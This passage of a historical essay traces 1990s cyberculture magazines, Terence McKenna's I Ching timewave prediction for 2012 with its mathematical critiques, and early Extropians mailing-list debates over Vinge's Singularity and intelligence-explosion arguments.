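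Kelly also asked Vinge about his dream in life, and Vinge said it was to be much smarter and live forever. But the idea worried him. He thought a mind that stayed at human capacity would run out of new thoughts after some thousands of years, so an immortal would have to keep growing. He compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic. At some point no blue remains, and the growth begins to look like death. When Kelly objected that it sounded more like birth, Vinge answered, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly." Leary and the editors of Mondo 2000 had not dwelt on this problem, but More had gone to Los Angeles to write a thesis on it.

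### Readers and advertisers

The magazines differed enormously in size. The figures are approximate because most come from the magazines' makers or from journalists who talked to them.

| Magazine | Copies | Where the money came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Frontiers, 1984–1988 | 1,500 to 2,000 at first, 18,000 by 1988 | Friends in the psychedelic scene, small advertisers |
| Extropy, 1988–1996 | 50 for the first issue | The editors, later the Extropy Institute |
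| Mondo 2000, 1989–1998 | About 12,000 at first, about 100,000 at its peak in 1993 | Kennedy, software companies, later larger advertisers |
| Wired, from 1993 | About 100,000 at the end of 1993, 300,000 by 1996 | Investors, including the publisher Condé Nast |

Mondo 2000's circulation peaked in 1993, the year Time put cyberpunk on its cover. Wired matched that circulation within its first year, and three years later it was selling three times as many copies. The advertising had changed long before that. The first issue of High Frontiers carried an advertisement for Pyravid International. Five years later, in the first issue of Mondo 2000, Autodesk used the language of LSD to sell software for cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, calling it "a mind-expanding aid to your imagination".

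Sirius said that a substantial share of his readers worked in media and technology. In a critique of the magazine that Stevenson discusses, the film scholar Vivian Sobchack described them as people who dreamed of swashbuckling individualism and spent their days at computer consoles working for corporate America. *Back to the tedious future*, a 1993 review of the *User's Guide* in The Globe and Mail, summed up its brave new world as computers, drugs, French literary theory and more computers.

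### From style to business, and Dery's objection

Historians agree that the counterculture's style ended up serving business, but they explain this differently. McCray traces the connection to the 1970s, when the campaign for space colonies brought together hippies who wanted new kinds of community and libertarians who wanted to escape regulation. Some of its members later founded private rocket companies. This alliance was twenty years old by the time Wired appeared. McCray quotes a well-known phrase for its later form, the "Californian ideology", which combined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies".

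Stevenson looks at office work instead. Borrowing from the literary scholar Alan Liu, he argues that people in technology jobs used "cool" to keep some distance from employers they had no intention of leaving. Mondo 2000 let them rebel with the same machines they used at work. Thomas Streeter's history *The Net Effect* (2011) adds that a romantic picture of the computer user as a creative rebel gave free-market ideas an emotional appeal that economic arguments lacked. These explanations are compatible. McCray's explains where the people came from, and Stevenson's and Streeter's help explain why so many others wanted to read about them.

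The critic Mark Dery, who had himself written for Mondo 2000, made the best-known contemporary objection in *Escape Velocity* (1996). The title refers to the speed a rocket needs to break free of a planet's gravity. Dery thought that many people in cyberculture imagined that technology would likewise carry them away from the body, scarcity and history, a belief he called "the theology of the ejector seat". People who expect to leave soon have little reason to address the problems they would leave behind, such as poverty, pollution and the power of the companies that own the machines. Sobchack had similarly complained that Mondo 2000 discussed access to information without relating it to economics, race or gender.

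Sirius answered a related complaint, that the liberation he advertised required expensive equipment. He said that whatever liberation Mondo offered cost $5.95, the price of an issue, and that nobody expects to own the gadgets in a film to enjoy it. This is a reasonable defence of entertainment, but it does not answer Dery's objection, because an audience that enjoys watching the future is not doing anything about it.

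The magazines' record is a better reply, because their contributors were often intensely political. Mondo 2000 covered the 1990 police raids on young hackers at length and interviewed the founders of the group that defended them, and the Extropians published proposals for private law and electronic cash. Talk of transcendence did not stop them from thinking about power. But nearly all of their politics was about keeping governments away from technology and its users. They said much less about Dery's question of who would own the machines, or about whether anyone outside the companies should have a say in what those companies built.

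## Terence McKenna's timewave and the date in 2012

Vinge gave a twenty-five-year range for the arrival of the Singularity, but Terence McKenna, the lecturer on psychedelic plants who had helped pay for High Frontiers, named a specific day. He believed, or at least told audiences, that a pattern in an ancient Chinese book charted all of history and ended in late 2012. During the 1990s he increasingly described that ending in terms of the internet, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and some listeners came to see him as a prophet of the Singularity.

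McKenna (1946–2000) grew up in a Colorado ranching town and began studying at Berkeley in 1965. The cultural anthropologist Graham St John published a biography of him, *Strange Attractor*, in 2025. An extract from it, *How DMT Converted Terence McKenna Into a Psychedelic Edge Runner*, describes a night in February 1966 when McKenna smoked DMT, whose effects last about ten minutes, and met what he called "self-transforming machine-elf creatures". In 1971 he and his younger brother Dennis travelled to La Chorrera, in the Colombian Amazon, where they took enormous quantities of mushrooms, marijuana and the plant brew ayahuasca. McKenna came back with the beginnings of a theory of time, which the brothers published in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975).

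The science journalist John Horgan, who interviewed McKenna in May 1999, summarized the theory in Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012). By Horgan's account, McKenna thought that in every process habit, which repeats and conserves, struggles against novelty, which creates and disrupts, and that novelty is winning. Stars made carbon, carbon made life possible, and life led to culture and then to machines, each building on the last. McKenna held that this progression had been speeding up since the Big Bang and was about to reach its end.

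St John (2023), in *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism*, traces much of this to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote of "concrescence", the growing together of many processes into one, and to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected evolution to culminate in an "Omega Point". Teilhard put his end point in the remote future, and McKenna described him as "me without drugs or immediacy". McKenna based his own, nearer date on a graph he called the timewave.

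### From the hexagrams to 384 numbers

The *I Ching* is a Chinese manual of divination built on 64 hexagrams. Each hexagram is a stack of six lines, each solid or broken, which allows 2^6 = 64 different stacks. Their traditional order, called the King Wen sequence, follows no obvious rule. In *The Syntax of Psychedelic Time*, a lecture at a bookshop, McKenna (1983) described how he had looked for one by counting the lines that change from each hexagram to the next. The first hexagram has six solid lines and the second has six broken ones, so the first value is 6. The series begins 6, 2, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2.

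McKenna noticed that exactly five lines never change at once, and that changes of two or four lines are unusually common. He told the audience that chance would have spread the values fairly evenly from one to six, so somebody must have arranged them. But chance would not spread them evenly. The number of differences between two random hexagrams follows the same distribution as the number of heads in six coin tosses, where three is the most likely result and six is rare. As McKenna himself explained, the sequence also consists of 32 pairs, in which the second hexagram is normally the first turned upside down. Turning a hexagram over always changes an even number of lines, and in the few pairs where this would change nothing, all six lines change instead. So half of the values have to be even, whatever order the pairs come in. A five could occur only at the 31 joins between pairs, where chance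 would produce about three of them, so finding none is mildly surprising, with odds of roughly one in twenty.

He then drew the values as a zigzag and found that a copy rotated by half a turn fitted the original only at the beginning and the end. The 63rd hexagram in one faced the 1st in the other, the 62nd faced the 2nd, and so on, so the numbers of each pair added up to 64. McKenna compared this to a magic square, but any consecutively numbered list gives a constant sum when paired with its own reverse.

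The 64 hexagrams have six lines each, or 384 in total, and McKenna used this number in the next step. He treated the doubled zigzag as a single line in a larger hexagram. He laid six copies end to end, then laid over them two copies stretched to three times the length and one stretched to six times, because a hexagram has six lines, two halves and one whole. In *Watkins Answered by Terence McKenna*, he says he turned the drawing into numbers by sorting the segments of the zigzag into thirteen types and giving them values. Adding the layers gives 384 whole numbers, one for each position. Only the order of the hexagrams comes from the *I Ching*. McKenna chose the rotation, the layers and the values, by his own account "under the instruction of the voices in my head".

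### From 384 days to 2012

McKenna connected his numbers to time through the moon. Thirteen lunar months last almost exactly 384 days, which suggested to him that the *I Ching* had once been a calendar. In the lecture he gave the length of a month as 29.29 days, "I believe", which would make 381 days. The correct figure is 29.53, which gives 383.9, so his total was right. But a fixed year of 384 days would drift against the seasons by almost 19 days each year, and the moon's motion doesn't explain why he then multiplied by 64.

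Multiplying 384 days by 64 gives 24,576 days, or 67 years and 104 days. Multiplying again gives 4,306 years, which McKenna matched to the time that the slow wobble of the earth's axis takes to carry the equinox through two signs of the zodiac. One can also divide. Counting back from the end date he finally chose, the cycles are these:

| Length | Calculation | Starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,306 years | 384 days × 64 × 64 | about 2300 BC |
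| 67 years 104 days | 384 days × 64 | 8 September 1945 |
| 384 days | 384 days | 3 December 2011 |
| 6 days | 384 days ÷ 64 | 15 December 2012 |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 384 days ÷ 64 ÷ 64 | early on 21 December 2012 |

The programmer Peter Meyer, who wrote the timewave software with McKenna, put the whole scheme into one formula. Meyer, in *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave*, says that his version takes the 384 numbers as given and "simply fractalizes them", meaning that it repeats the same shape at every scale. Let x be the number of days before the end, and let v(x) be the zigzag line through the 384 numbers, repeating every 384 days. The height of the timewave is then

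f(x) = Σ v(64^i · x) / 64^i,

where the sum runs over all whole numbers i, positive and negative. The term with i = 0 is the zigzag itself. The term with i = −1 is the same zigzag stretched over 67 years and made 64 times as tall, and the term with i = 1 squeezes it into six days and makes it 64 times shorter. A low point on the graph means high novelty.

Replacing x with 64x in the formula gives f(64x) = 64·f(x), so the wave has the same shape at any two dates whose distances from the end differ by a factor of 64. McKenna called such pairs resonances. The Battle of Hastings, 946 years before the end date, resonates with early March 1998, about 14 years and 9 months before it. On this theory, the years after 1945 replay the previous four thousand at 64 times the speed, and the last 384 days replay them again. Infinitely many replays fit before the final moment, much as a quantity can double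 infinitely many times before a finite date if its growth feeds on itself strongly enough. The formula reaches zero, which McKenna read as infinite novelty, when x is zero. This happens for any end date a user enters, so the formula cannot be used to predict when the end will come.

McKenna had to derive that date from past events, and he changed his mind about which events to use. According to St John, the first version of the wave started from the death of the brothers' mother, Hazelle, shortly before they went to the Amazon, and the ending it led McKenna to expect soon afterwards did not happen. In later versions, the last 67-year cycle began with the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Adding 24,576 days to 6 August 1945 gives 18 November 2012, but in the 1983 lecture McKenna named 12 November 2012 and said he had found it by sliding the wave along the past until it fitted.

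The final date, 21 December 2012, matches the end of a great cycle in the ancient Maya calendar. McKenna told Horgan that he had learned of the match only after making his prediction, and called it a "huge--quote unquote--coincidence". The 1983 lecture contradicts this, because he was still giving the November date then but remarked that somebody had already brought up the Maya calendar. His November date was only weeks from the Maya one, which is a curious coincidence, but the two fell on the same day because he moved his. The change also moved the start of the last cycle from the day of the Hiroshima bombing to a day in September 1945 on which nothing notable happened.

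### Two objections

For about twenty years nobody examined the arithmetic closely. Then the young British mathematician Matthew Watkins met McKenna at the Maya ruins of Palenque in Mexico. Watkins (1996), in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, reports McKenna's claim that nobody had brought him a serious mathematical critique before. McKenna suggested the title and proposed that they write the piece together. In his introduction to it, he called Watkins's critique the strongest and most interesting yet.

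Watkins found an unjustified step in the calculation of the 384 numbers. Halfway along each copy of the zigzag, the procedure reverses a sign, as if someone had given the graph half a twist. McKenna had said that the numbers preserve certain qualities of the original drawing, such as the direction and spacing of its lines. The twist prevents this, and McKenna could not remember adding it. *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, a later defence of the theory, quotes Watkins's conclusion that McKenna must justify the "half twist" or "abandon the timewave theory altogether".

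Another enthusiast, John Sheliak, tried to fix the calculation by treating the lines of the drawing as vectors, which have a direction as well as a length. This gave him a consistent procedure without the unexplained reversal. McKenna welcomed the result. But Sheliak's numbers differed from the old ones, and McKenna had been telling audiences for years that the old wave fitted history very well. If that fit had meant anything, a different wave with the same end date should have fitted noticeably worse. *Articles on this Website*, an index of timewave writings, includes an article by Meyer called "The Four Number Sets", so believers eventually had several versions of the wave.

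The critic Mark Dery raised a simpler, non-mathematical objection when he interviewed McKenna. Dery (1996), in *Terence McKenna Meets the Machine Elves of Hyperspace*, pointed out that prophets had always picked arbitrary end dates, found plenty of evidence for them and then watched the day pass. McKenna's partial answer was that the wave has a fixed shape, so sliding it to fit the French Revolution also determines how it must look in classical Greece. Since only the wave's position can be adjusted, and it must match thousands of years of events, the theory ought to be easy to refute.

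The timewave is hard to test against history because no one can measure novelty. When Horgan asked whether Nazi Germany, the hydrogen bomb and AIDS counted as novelty, McKenna said that novelty could bring suffering but that some kind of progress usually came out of it. Someone who can count either a catastrophe or a renaissance as novelty, and who chooses the events while looking at the graph, will nearly always find a match. The graph makes this easier because it turns so often. In the 4,306-year cycle, each of the 384 steps lasts about eleven years, and smaller ripples lie on top, so no event is more than about six years from a possible turn. Matching the wave to the age of Pericles therefore could not have shown whether the end date fell in November or December 2012, and probably could not have ruled out some date years away.

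McKenna accepted that he needed an impartial test and suggested one to Dery. A thousand professors of history would each name the ten most important turning points of the last 5,000 years, and a statistician would find the end date that made the wave best fit their answers. This would have been a real improvement, but it would still have needed a comparison with random zigzags, because some end date will always fit best, even for a meaningless curve.

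McKenna was less rigorous about what would happen on the day itself. He gave Dery answers ranging from "nothing at all" to the oceans boiling and the dead rising. Dery objected that a theory compatible with nothing happening cannot fail. McKenna replied by going back to the curve-matching, and said he leaned towards neither extreme.

### The internet and thinking machines

McKenna was interested in computers before he developed the timewave. St John's essay *Zone Ghost in the Machine* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025) describes an unpublished 1970 manuscript, "Post Electric Thought", in which McKenna imagined a worldwide electronic community. He wrote that a computer with access to all information would be "the world's most powerful interdisciplinary intellect". When the web arrived, he welcomed it as what he had been waiting for. In a 1995 conversation in Hawaii with the mathematician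 Ralph Abraham and the biologist Rupert Sheldrake, he said the internet dissolves national and class boundaries. He pictured a few hundred million people living simply on a healthy earth and seeing "menus hanging in space" whenever they closed their eyes.

Nanotechnology was part of the same fantasy. In a lecture that Dery quoted back to him, McKenna described machines shrunk until they vanish into nature, so that people live naked in paradise and can get manufactured goods just by thinking of them. Dery asked how this fitted with another lecture, in which McKenna had called technology a "demonic pact". McKenna answered that people can neither go back nor stand still, so they need a "forward escape" through technology.

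In the 1996 interview, McKenna also argued from trend lines. He told Dery that if one extends the curves of technological progress, some time after the turn of the century "they seem to go asymptotic or become infinite". Exponential curves do not do this, but the argument gave him a reason to expect an end soon that did not depend on hexagrams. Dery had sent him articles by the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a computer at the end of the universe could bring everyone back to life. McKenna replied within weeks that computing might allow some of Tipler's scenarios by 2012.

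Artificial intelligence became more prominent in McKenna's talks the following year. In *Terence McKenna, Live at Esalen, 8/5/1997*, a recording that the Esalen Institute released in 2026, he borrowed the name Wintermute from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and imagined a newly conscious machine asking what it was. He thought that in a world managed by machines, people might turn to what machines do badly, such as art. In a 1998 discussion with Abraham and Sheldrake, he said that "the AI may be upon us without warning", according to the notes to *1998, UC Santa Cruz*.

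McKenna discussed machine intelligence most fully in *Future of Art* (McKenna, 1998), a talk given on 7 August. He said that he had long agreed with AI researchers who thought machine minds were a foolish idea, but that "all those voices have fallen silent", which was hardly true in 1998. He said that computers around the world had become "telepathic" in ten years because they now communicated with one another. They already helped to manage power grids, oil tankers and currencies, he said, and people liked the results. Engineers were also building networks that could draw as much computing power to a problem as it required. McKenna argued that an intelligence that awoke in such a network could take whatever it needed, and might do in "a long morning on the net" what had taken human evolution 100,000 years.

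This idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion. McKenna said he got it from Hans Moravec, whose forecasts Vinge had also used, and credited him with the warning that "we may not know what hit us". He recommended George Dyson's history *Darwin Among the Machines* and spent much of the talk on the novels of Greg Egan, whose characters copy themselves into computers. Vinge and the Extropians do not appear in the talk or in his long interview with Dery. St John writes that McKenna "lent his weight" to extropianism, but this describes a resemblance of ideas more than a documented influence. McKenna seems to have picked up the idea of machine superintelligence from science writers and novelists, as many readers of Wired did.

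McKenna also arrived at the idea of a prediction horizon, apparently on his own. In the August talk he said that imagining what a superintelligence would be like is an impossible problem "because you ain't one". He also used the word "singularity" freely, but he took it from physics. In *Dreaming Awake at the End of Time* (McKenna, 1998), a lecture in San Francisco that December, he defined a singularity as "just a place where you agree that the rules are canceled". Cosmologists put one at the beginning of the universe, but McKenna thought one was far more likely to occur at the end, among minds, machines and languages, than in an empty void. Dery had already told him that this misstates the Big Bang theory, because physicists do not claim to know that the universe came from nothing, only that their calculations stop at an early moment.

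### McKenna's end and Vinge's

By 1998 the two men's forecasts sounded alike, but their reasoning differed. Both men predicted a superhuman intelligence, a sudden transition and a future nobody could describe.

| | McKenna | Vinge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | An "attractor" in the future that draws the universe towards complexity | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence |
| Evidence | The fit of the timewave, and the quickening of change since the Big Bang | Decades of improvement in computer hardware |
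| Date | 21 December 2012 | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| What a believer should do | Take psychedelics, make art and help with the birth | Work on intelligence amplification and try to set better starting conditions |

The most important difference between Vinge and McKenna is that Vinge's Singularity required superhuman minds. For McKenna, artificial intelligence was only one candidate for the final event. He told Horgan that it might also be a time machine, an alien spaceship or an asteroid "a mile and a half wide". Proof that computers will never think would therefore have refuted Vinge but not McKenna. McKenna also believed that the end was causing the history that led to it, whereas in Vinge's account causes come before their effects, as they do in the rest of science. McKenna thought that prophets and flying-saucer witnesses were seeing reflections that the final object cast back through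 time.

In the December lecture, McKenna also argued at length for an imminent end without using the timewave. He said that the universe has become more complex over time, at an increasing rate. If this continues, a week will eventually contain more change than the previous thirteen billion years, and later a minute will. He thought it absurd to expect such an old trend to reverse. But a trend can level off without reversing, and he gave no unit for measuring change. Change may also seem to speed up partly because people know far more about the last century than about any earlier one and consider more of its events important. When he relied on this argument alone, McKenna was relaxed about the date, allowing that people could argue for 2000, 2012 or 3000, and he called the timewave "a mathematical game".

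McKenna regularly asked his listeners to act, even though the timewave, with its fixed date, looks like the clearest case of an event that nobody could hasten or prevent. He also told the August audience that machine intelligence was too far along to turn back, and the December audience that "absolutely no one" was in control of the world. But in the lecture *The Birth of a New Humanity* (McKenna, 1992), he suggested that individuals could ease the transition by acting as midwives. In San Francisco he said that people "near the levers of the human machine" had an immense obligation, and he supposed that many of them were in the room or lived within a hundred miles of it. He also said there that human beings should begin to design the whole planet consciously.

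The image of the midwife reconciles the two attitudes fairly well. A midwife does not decide whether there will be a birth, but a bad midwife can lose the mother and child. Vinge took a similar position, but he listed projects that a laboratory could start right away, whereas McKenna advised people to take psychedelics, learn software and make beautiful things. McKenna acknowledged the lack of practical projects at the end of the August talk, when he said that the technologies to do almost anything were arriving but that people lacked "a political agenda, a plan".

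### Raves, tapes and one neuroscientist

McKenna reached most of his audience by voice. Companies sold cassettes of his lectures by phone, and fans could buy the Timewave Zero program from an address in Berkeley. Dance musicians took to him early. "Re:Evolution", his collaboration with the British group The Shamen, reached number 18 in the UK singles chart. On it he says that "history is ending" and that his listeners will live through the transition. Other electronic acts sampled him, and St John thinks his voice may be the most sampled in electronic music. In December 1998 he told the San Francisco audience that he had "spoken three times and raved twice" in the past week or so.

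Some ravers adopted McKenna's date as well as his voice. Terence McKenna Archives' *Terence McKenna Birthday Raffle Acquisitions (2017)* reproduces the editorial of a rave journal named after the day in 2012. The editors gave three reasons for the name, which were McKenna's prediction, the Maya calendar, and a remark by the writer Robert Anton Wilson that he could not project possible futures beyond that date. They presented these as independent sources that agreed, although McKenna had adjusted his date to match the Maya one. Grant Morrison's comic *The Invisibles*, which DC published from 1994 to 2000, had a similar mixture of magic, drugs and conspiracy. Its story ends on 22 December 2012, when humanity passes into another state, so readers could pick up the date without hearing about the hexagrams behind McKenna's theory.

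Horgan wanted to know whether McKenna believed any of it, so he went to hear him speak in Manhattan in May 1999. He sat behind a man he calls Glen, who owned all McKenna's books and hoped to learn more precisely what would happen in 2012. In his talk, McKenna said that computers would soon be smarter than any human, and that if the new intelligence lacked a bodhisattva's compassion, "our ass is probably grass". At lunch the next day, Horgan asked him whether he thought the apocalypse would come on 21 December 2012. McKenna said "Well..." and then "No." He described the timewave as one model of history, "a trillion to one shot", and himself as a "visionary fool". When Horgan told him about Glen, McKenna nodded ruefully and said that his job was to teach people how weird the world is.

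He had given Dery a similar answer three years earlier, saying that "as a rationalist I don't take it seriously at all" but that he was puzzled because the theory worked so well. Unlike an ordinary prophet, he published his strongest critic. But he also spent a quarter of a century on the wave, sold software for it, and let audiences hear the date without the disclaimer. St John says the wave may have been one of the century's most obsessive jokes, but also reads it as the work of a grieving son who wanted a victory over death. He compares McKenna in this respect with Ray Kurzweil, who lost his father. Two weeks after the lunch with Horgan, McKenna had a seizure, and doctors found a brain tumour. He died on 3 April 2000.

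*A Singular Man* (UCSC Science Notes, 2012) describes how McKenna's taped Esalen lectures influenced its writer, who used to listen to them on the couch in the dark as a student in the mid-1990s. McKenna's idea of ever faster novelty became a way of seeing the world, and evidence for it seemed to be everywhere: the internet was spreading, computing power was doubling every two years, biologists were learning to read and change genes, and robotics was bringing mind and machine together. The writer found this reassuring because it suggested that the end of the world might be a beginning. The writer later became a neuroscientist, partly because of McKenna's descriptions of what psychedelics do to vision.

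This is one person's recollection, written more than fifteen years later, but it shows how easily a listener could connect McKenna's idea to the technological Singularity. The essay calls his prediction "the singularity" and supports it with Moore's law, and it never mentions the *I Ching*. It also says that the Timewave Zero program took in all the major events of human history and projected a spike of novelty in December 2012, but the program used no historical events. It drew the same curve every time, and the user chose where the curve ended.

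## The Extropians mailing list and the first websites, 1996 to 1999

In the late 1990s, people argued about Vinge's Singularity mostly by email, on a list the Extropians had started in 1991. A program forwarded each message to every subscriber, so a student in Stockholm or a novelist in Melbourne could answer an economist in Berkeley within the hour.

Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, who had both written for *Extropy*, posted often. Other members included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher working on his doctorate in London; Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer still in his teens. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Clemmensen (1997) recalled that a group of members had begun discussing the Singularity the year before, and that some of them expected it within fifty years.

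Members did much of their explaining by linking to essays. When somebody asked Damien Sullivan, one of the list's sceptics, to clarify an objection, Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: The Singularity* with the address of Sullivan's essay against the idea, on a Caltech server. A copy of Vinge's essay was on the robotics pages of Carnegie Mellon University, where Hans Moravec worked.

Newcomers who asked the list about the singularity could get contradictory answers. In August 1999 Clint O'Dell asked what people meant by "surviving singularity". Eugene Leitl replied that getting there meant crossing "a sea of turmoil", which he said might be too much for monkeys like us. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, called this untrue. He wrote that, given a self-improving program and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet, the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic",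 though he qualified this with "Or at least that's the idea."

### One reader's conversion

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list how he had come to the idea. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's amused account of cryonics, space colonies and nanotechnology, and dreamed of copying his mind into a computer, building his own planet and walking through his favourite fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that the creation of greater intelligences would bring history to a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought at once that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

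A few months later he wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" and put it on the web. He announced it to the list on 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). By his own summary, he tried to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

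The essay's best-known passage turned a familiar observation into a countdown. Computer speeds double about every two years, and human engineers do the work. Suppose that computers as capable as people take over. After two years they have doubled their own speed. The next doubling takes them another two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The one after that takes six months, then three. The intervals add up to

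2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the formula gives infinite speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985, but Yudkowsky's version was short enough to repeat from memory.

In the version of Yudkowsky's essay that Hanson quoted to the list in 1998, computers would match people in about 2035. Yudkowsky kept revising the page, and the opening lines that Papworth (2005) copied into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gave 2021. Papworth compared them to a joke forecast that extended the supposed growth in Elvis impersonators until they made up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a fair warning about extending trend lines. The essay's arithmetic also depends on an unstated assumption that Good's argument shares, that design is the bottleneck.

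Within weeks the list had a thread called "Singularity-worship". In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky replied that he had been unable to work out the meaning of life, so he had settled for finding it through the Singularity. He argued that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers (Vinge's name for superhuman minds in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*) would know it and behave ethically. If human lives have none, he had no ethical objection to the Powers grinding people up for spare atoms, though he was confident they would not. He asked whether that was "sufficiently atheist for you".

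By September 1998 he thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He still expected the Powers to be ethical but no longer thought that this would keep them from taking people apart. He saw the change as progress because he believed that a good philosophy contradicts its owner's wishes. But he also wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would be much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%. This was an odd position for an admirer of evidence, since it meant that nothing he could learn about the danger, short of near certainty, would change what he did.

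### The Spike

The first book on the subject for general readers also owed a good deal to the list. Broderick's *The Spike* appeared in Australia in 1997, and Broderick (2012) called it the first book-length consideration of the technological Singularity. He named the book after the shape he expected on a graph of progress against time. In 2012, he described the curve as a series of S-curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then fast, and a new one takes over as it levels off. This partly answers the objection that all growth runs into limits, since the limits apply to particular technologies, though a successor may not always be ready.

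Broderick was a member of the list and wrote about other members in *The Spike*, some of them in a long footnote. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) warned his fellow members that the book discussed them bluntly and that its index left them out. Broderick devoted about six pages to Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky read that Broderick was horrified by his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains, he stopped reading and spent a frantic day writing a web page on the ethics of the subject.

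He mainly complained that Broderick described life after the Singularity, which nobody could get right, when people "should be figuring out how to get there". In the same review, though, he compared the Singularity to a tidal wave "rushing at us inexorably whether we say yea or nay". He seems to have thought that the Singularity was certain, but that people's work would determine when and how it happened.

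The general public was slower to respond. In *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported that he had given many radio interviews, but that surprisingly few newspapers or magazines had reviewed the book and two of the reviews were "venomous and patronising". When an American edition came out in 2001, the Publishers Weekly reviewer, in *THE SPIKE*, thought it might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience but that its vocabulary might be too specialised for the average reader. The novelist Norman Spinrad was harsher, complaining that the book seemed to forget that such speculation is a kind of science fiction. Broderick (2001) passed Spinrad's review on to the list in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*.

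### The debate of 1998

Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. He tried to fix this by having everyone discuss the same author. He told the list that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen people, including Hanson, wrote comments, and Vinge replied to all of them. An open discussion followed on the list for two weeks from 6 September 1998, during which Vinge and the commenters were to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line (Hanson 1998, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*).

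Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of them contributed. Most of those who did were already on the list and liked the idea, so its most careful early critics were largely enthusiasts. Because of this, hardly any of them raised the objection Vinge said he had heard most often in earlier conversations, that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind. They mostly attacked his claims about how fast things would move once such a machine existed and how little anyone could know about what would follow.

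### Hanson's engineer

Hanson's own comment tested the intelligence explosion with an imaginary engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. Suppose that the first improvement takes a month. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer does the next one 1% quicker, and the whole series takes

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months.

Infinitely many improvements fit into about eight and a half years, and the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity. Hanson thought the weak point was the assumption that the task stays equally hard, because people make the easy improvements first.

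Suppose instead that each step is 1% harder than the one before. The extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, every step takes a month, and growth is merely exponential. If each step is 2% harder, the steps get longer. About 70 steps double the engineer's intelligence, so the three cases compare like this:

| | Equally hard | 1% harder each step | 2% harder each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 51 months | 70 months | 100 months |
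| Second doubling | 25 months | 70 months | 200 months |
| Third doubling | 13 months | 70 months | 400 months |

In the last column, intelligence rises in almost a straight line. So a difference of two percentage points in difficulty determines whether intelligence reaches infinity within a decade or just grows steadily, and nobody in 1998 had a way to measure the difficulty.

Hanson argued from experience that difficulty does rise. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first, and the return to further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' designs had become harder too. These examples are reasonable, but none involves a mind that rewrites itself, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Singularity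 Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long web page written after the debate. He argued that because people do not wire their own brains, the history of human intelligence is a poor guide to a program that can rewrite itself.

Hanson also objected, as an economist, that a one-time fall in the cost of thinking would raise output once but not necessarily make later growth faster. He did not rule out explosive growth, however. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) proposed that the world economy has a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, he thought the switch to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half.

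The argument continued on the list, as a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) shows. Hanson quoted the countdown from "Staring into the Singularity" and asked which researchers it counted. If they were all of humanity, he argued, the population had tripled since 1930 but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. If they were only hardware designers, he doubted that hiring twice as many next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. Sullivan pointed out that the feedback already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive rather than exponential.

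Finney thought that computers might make little difference to progress until their total power passed some threshold, and a large difference after that. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double only every two years or so, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. That would still be about ten times as fast as the world economy grew in the 1990s.

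Alexander Chislenko, another list member, was suspicious of the curves themselves. He observed that people pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak. They had first plotted population and then energy use, and the growth of both had slowed. They had then turned to expansion into space, and moved on to computer speed before that expansion had time to slow. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

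### A surge through slow institutions

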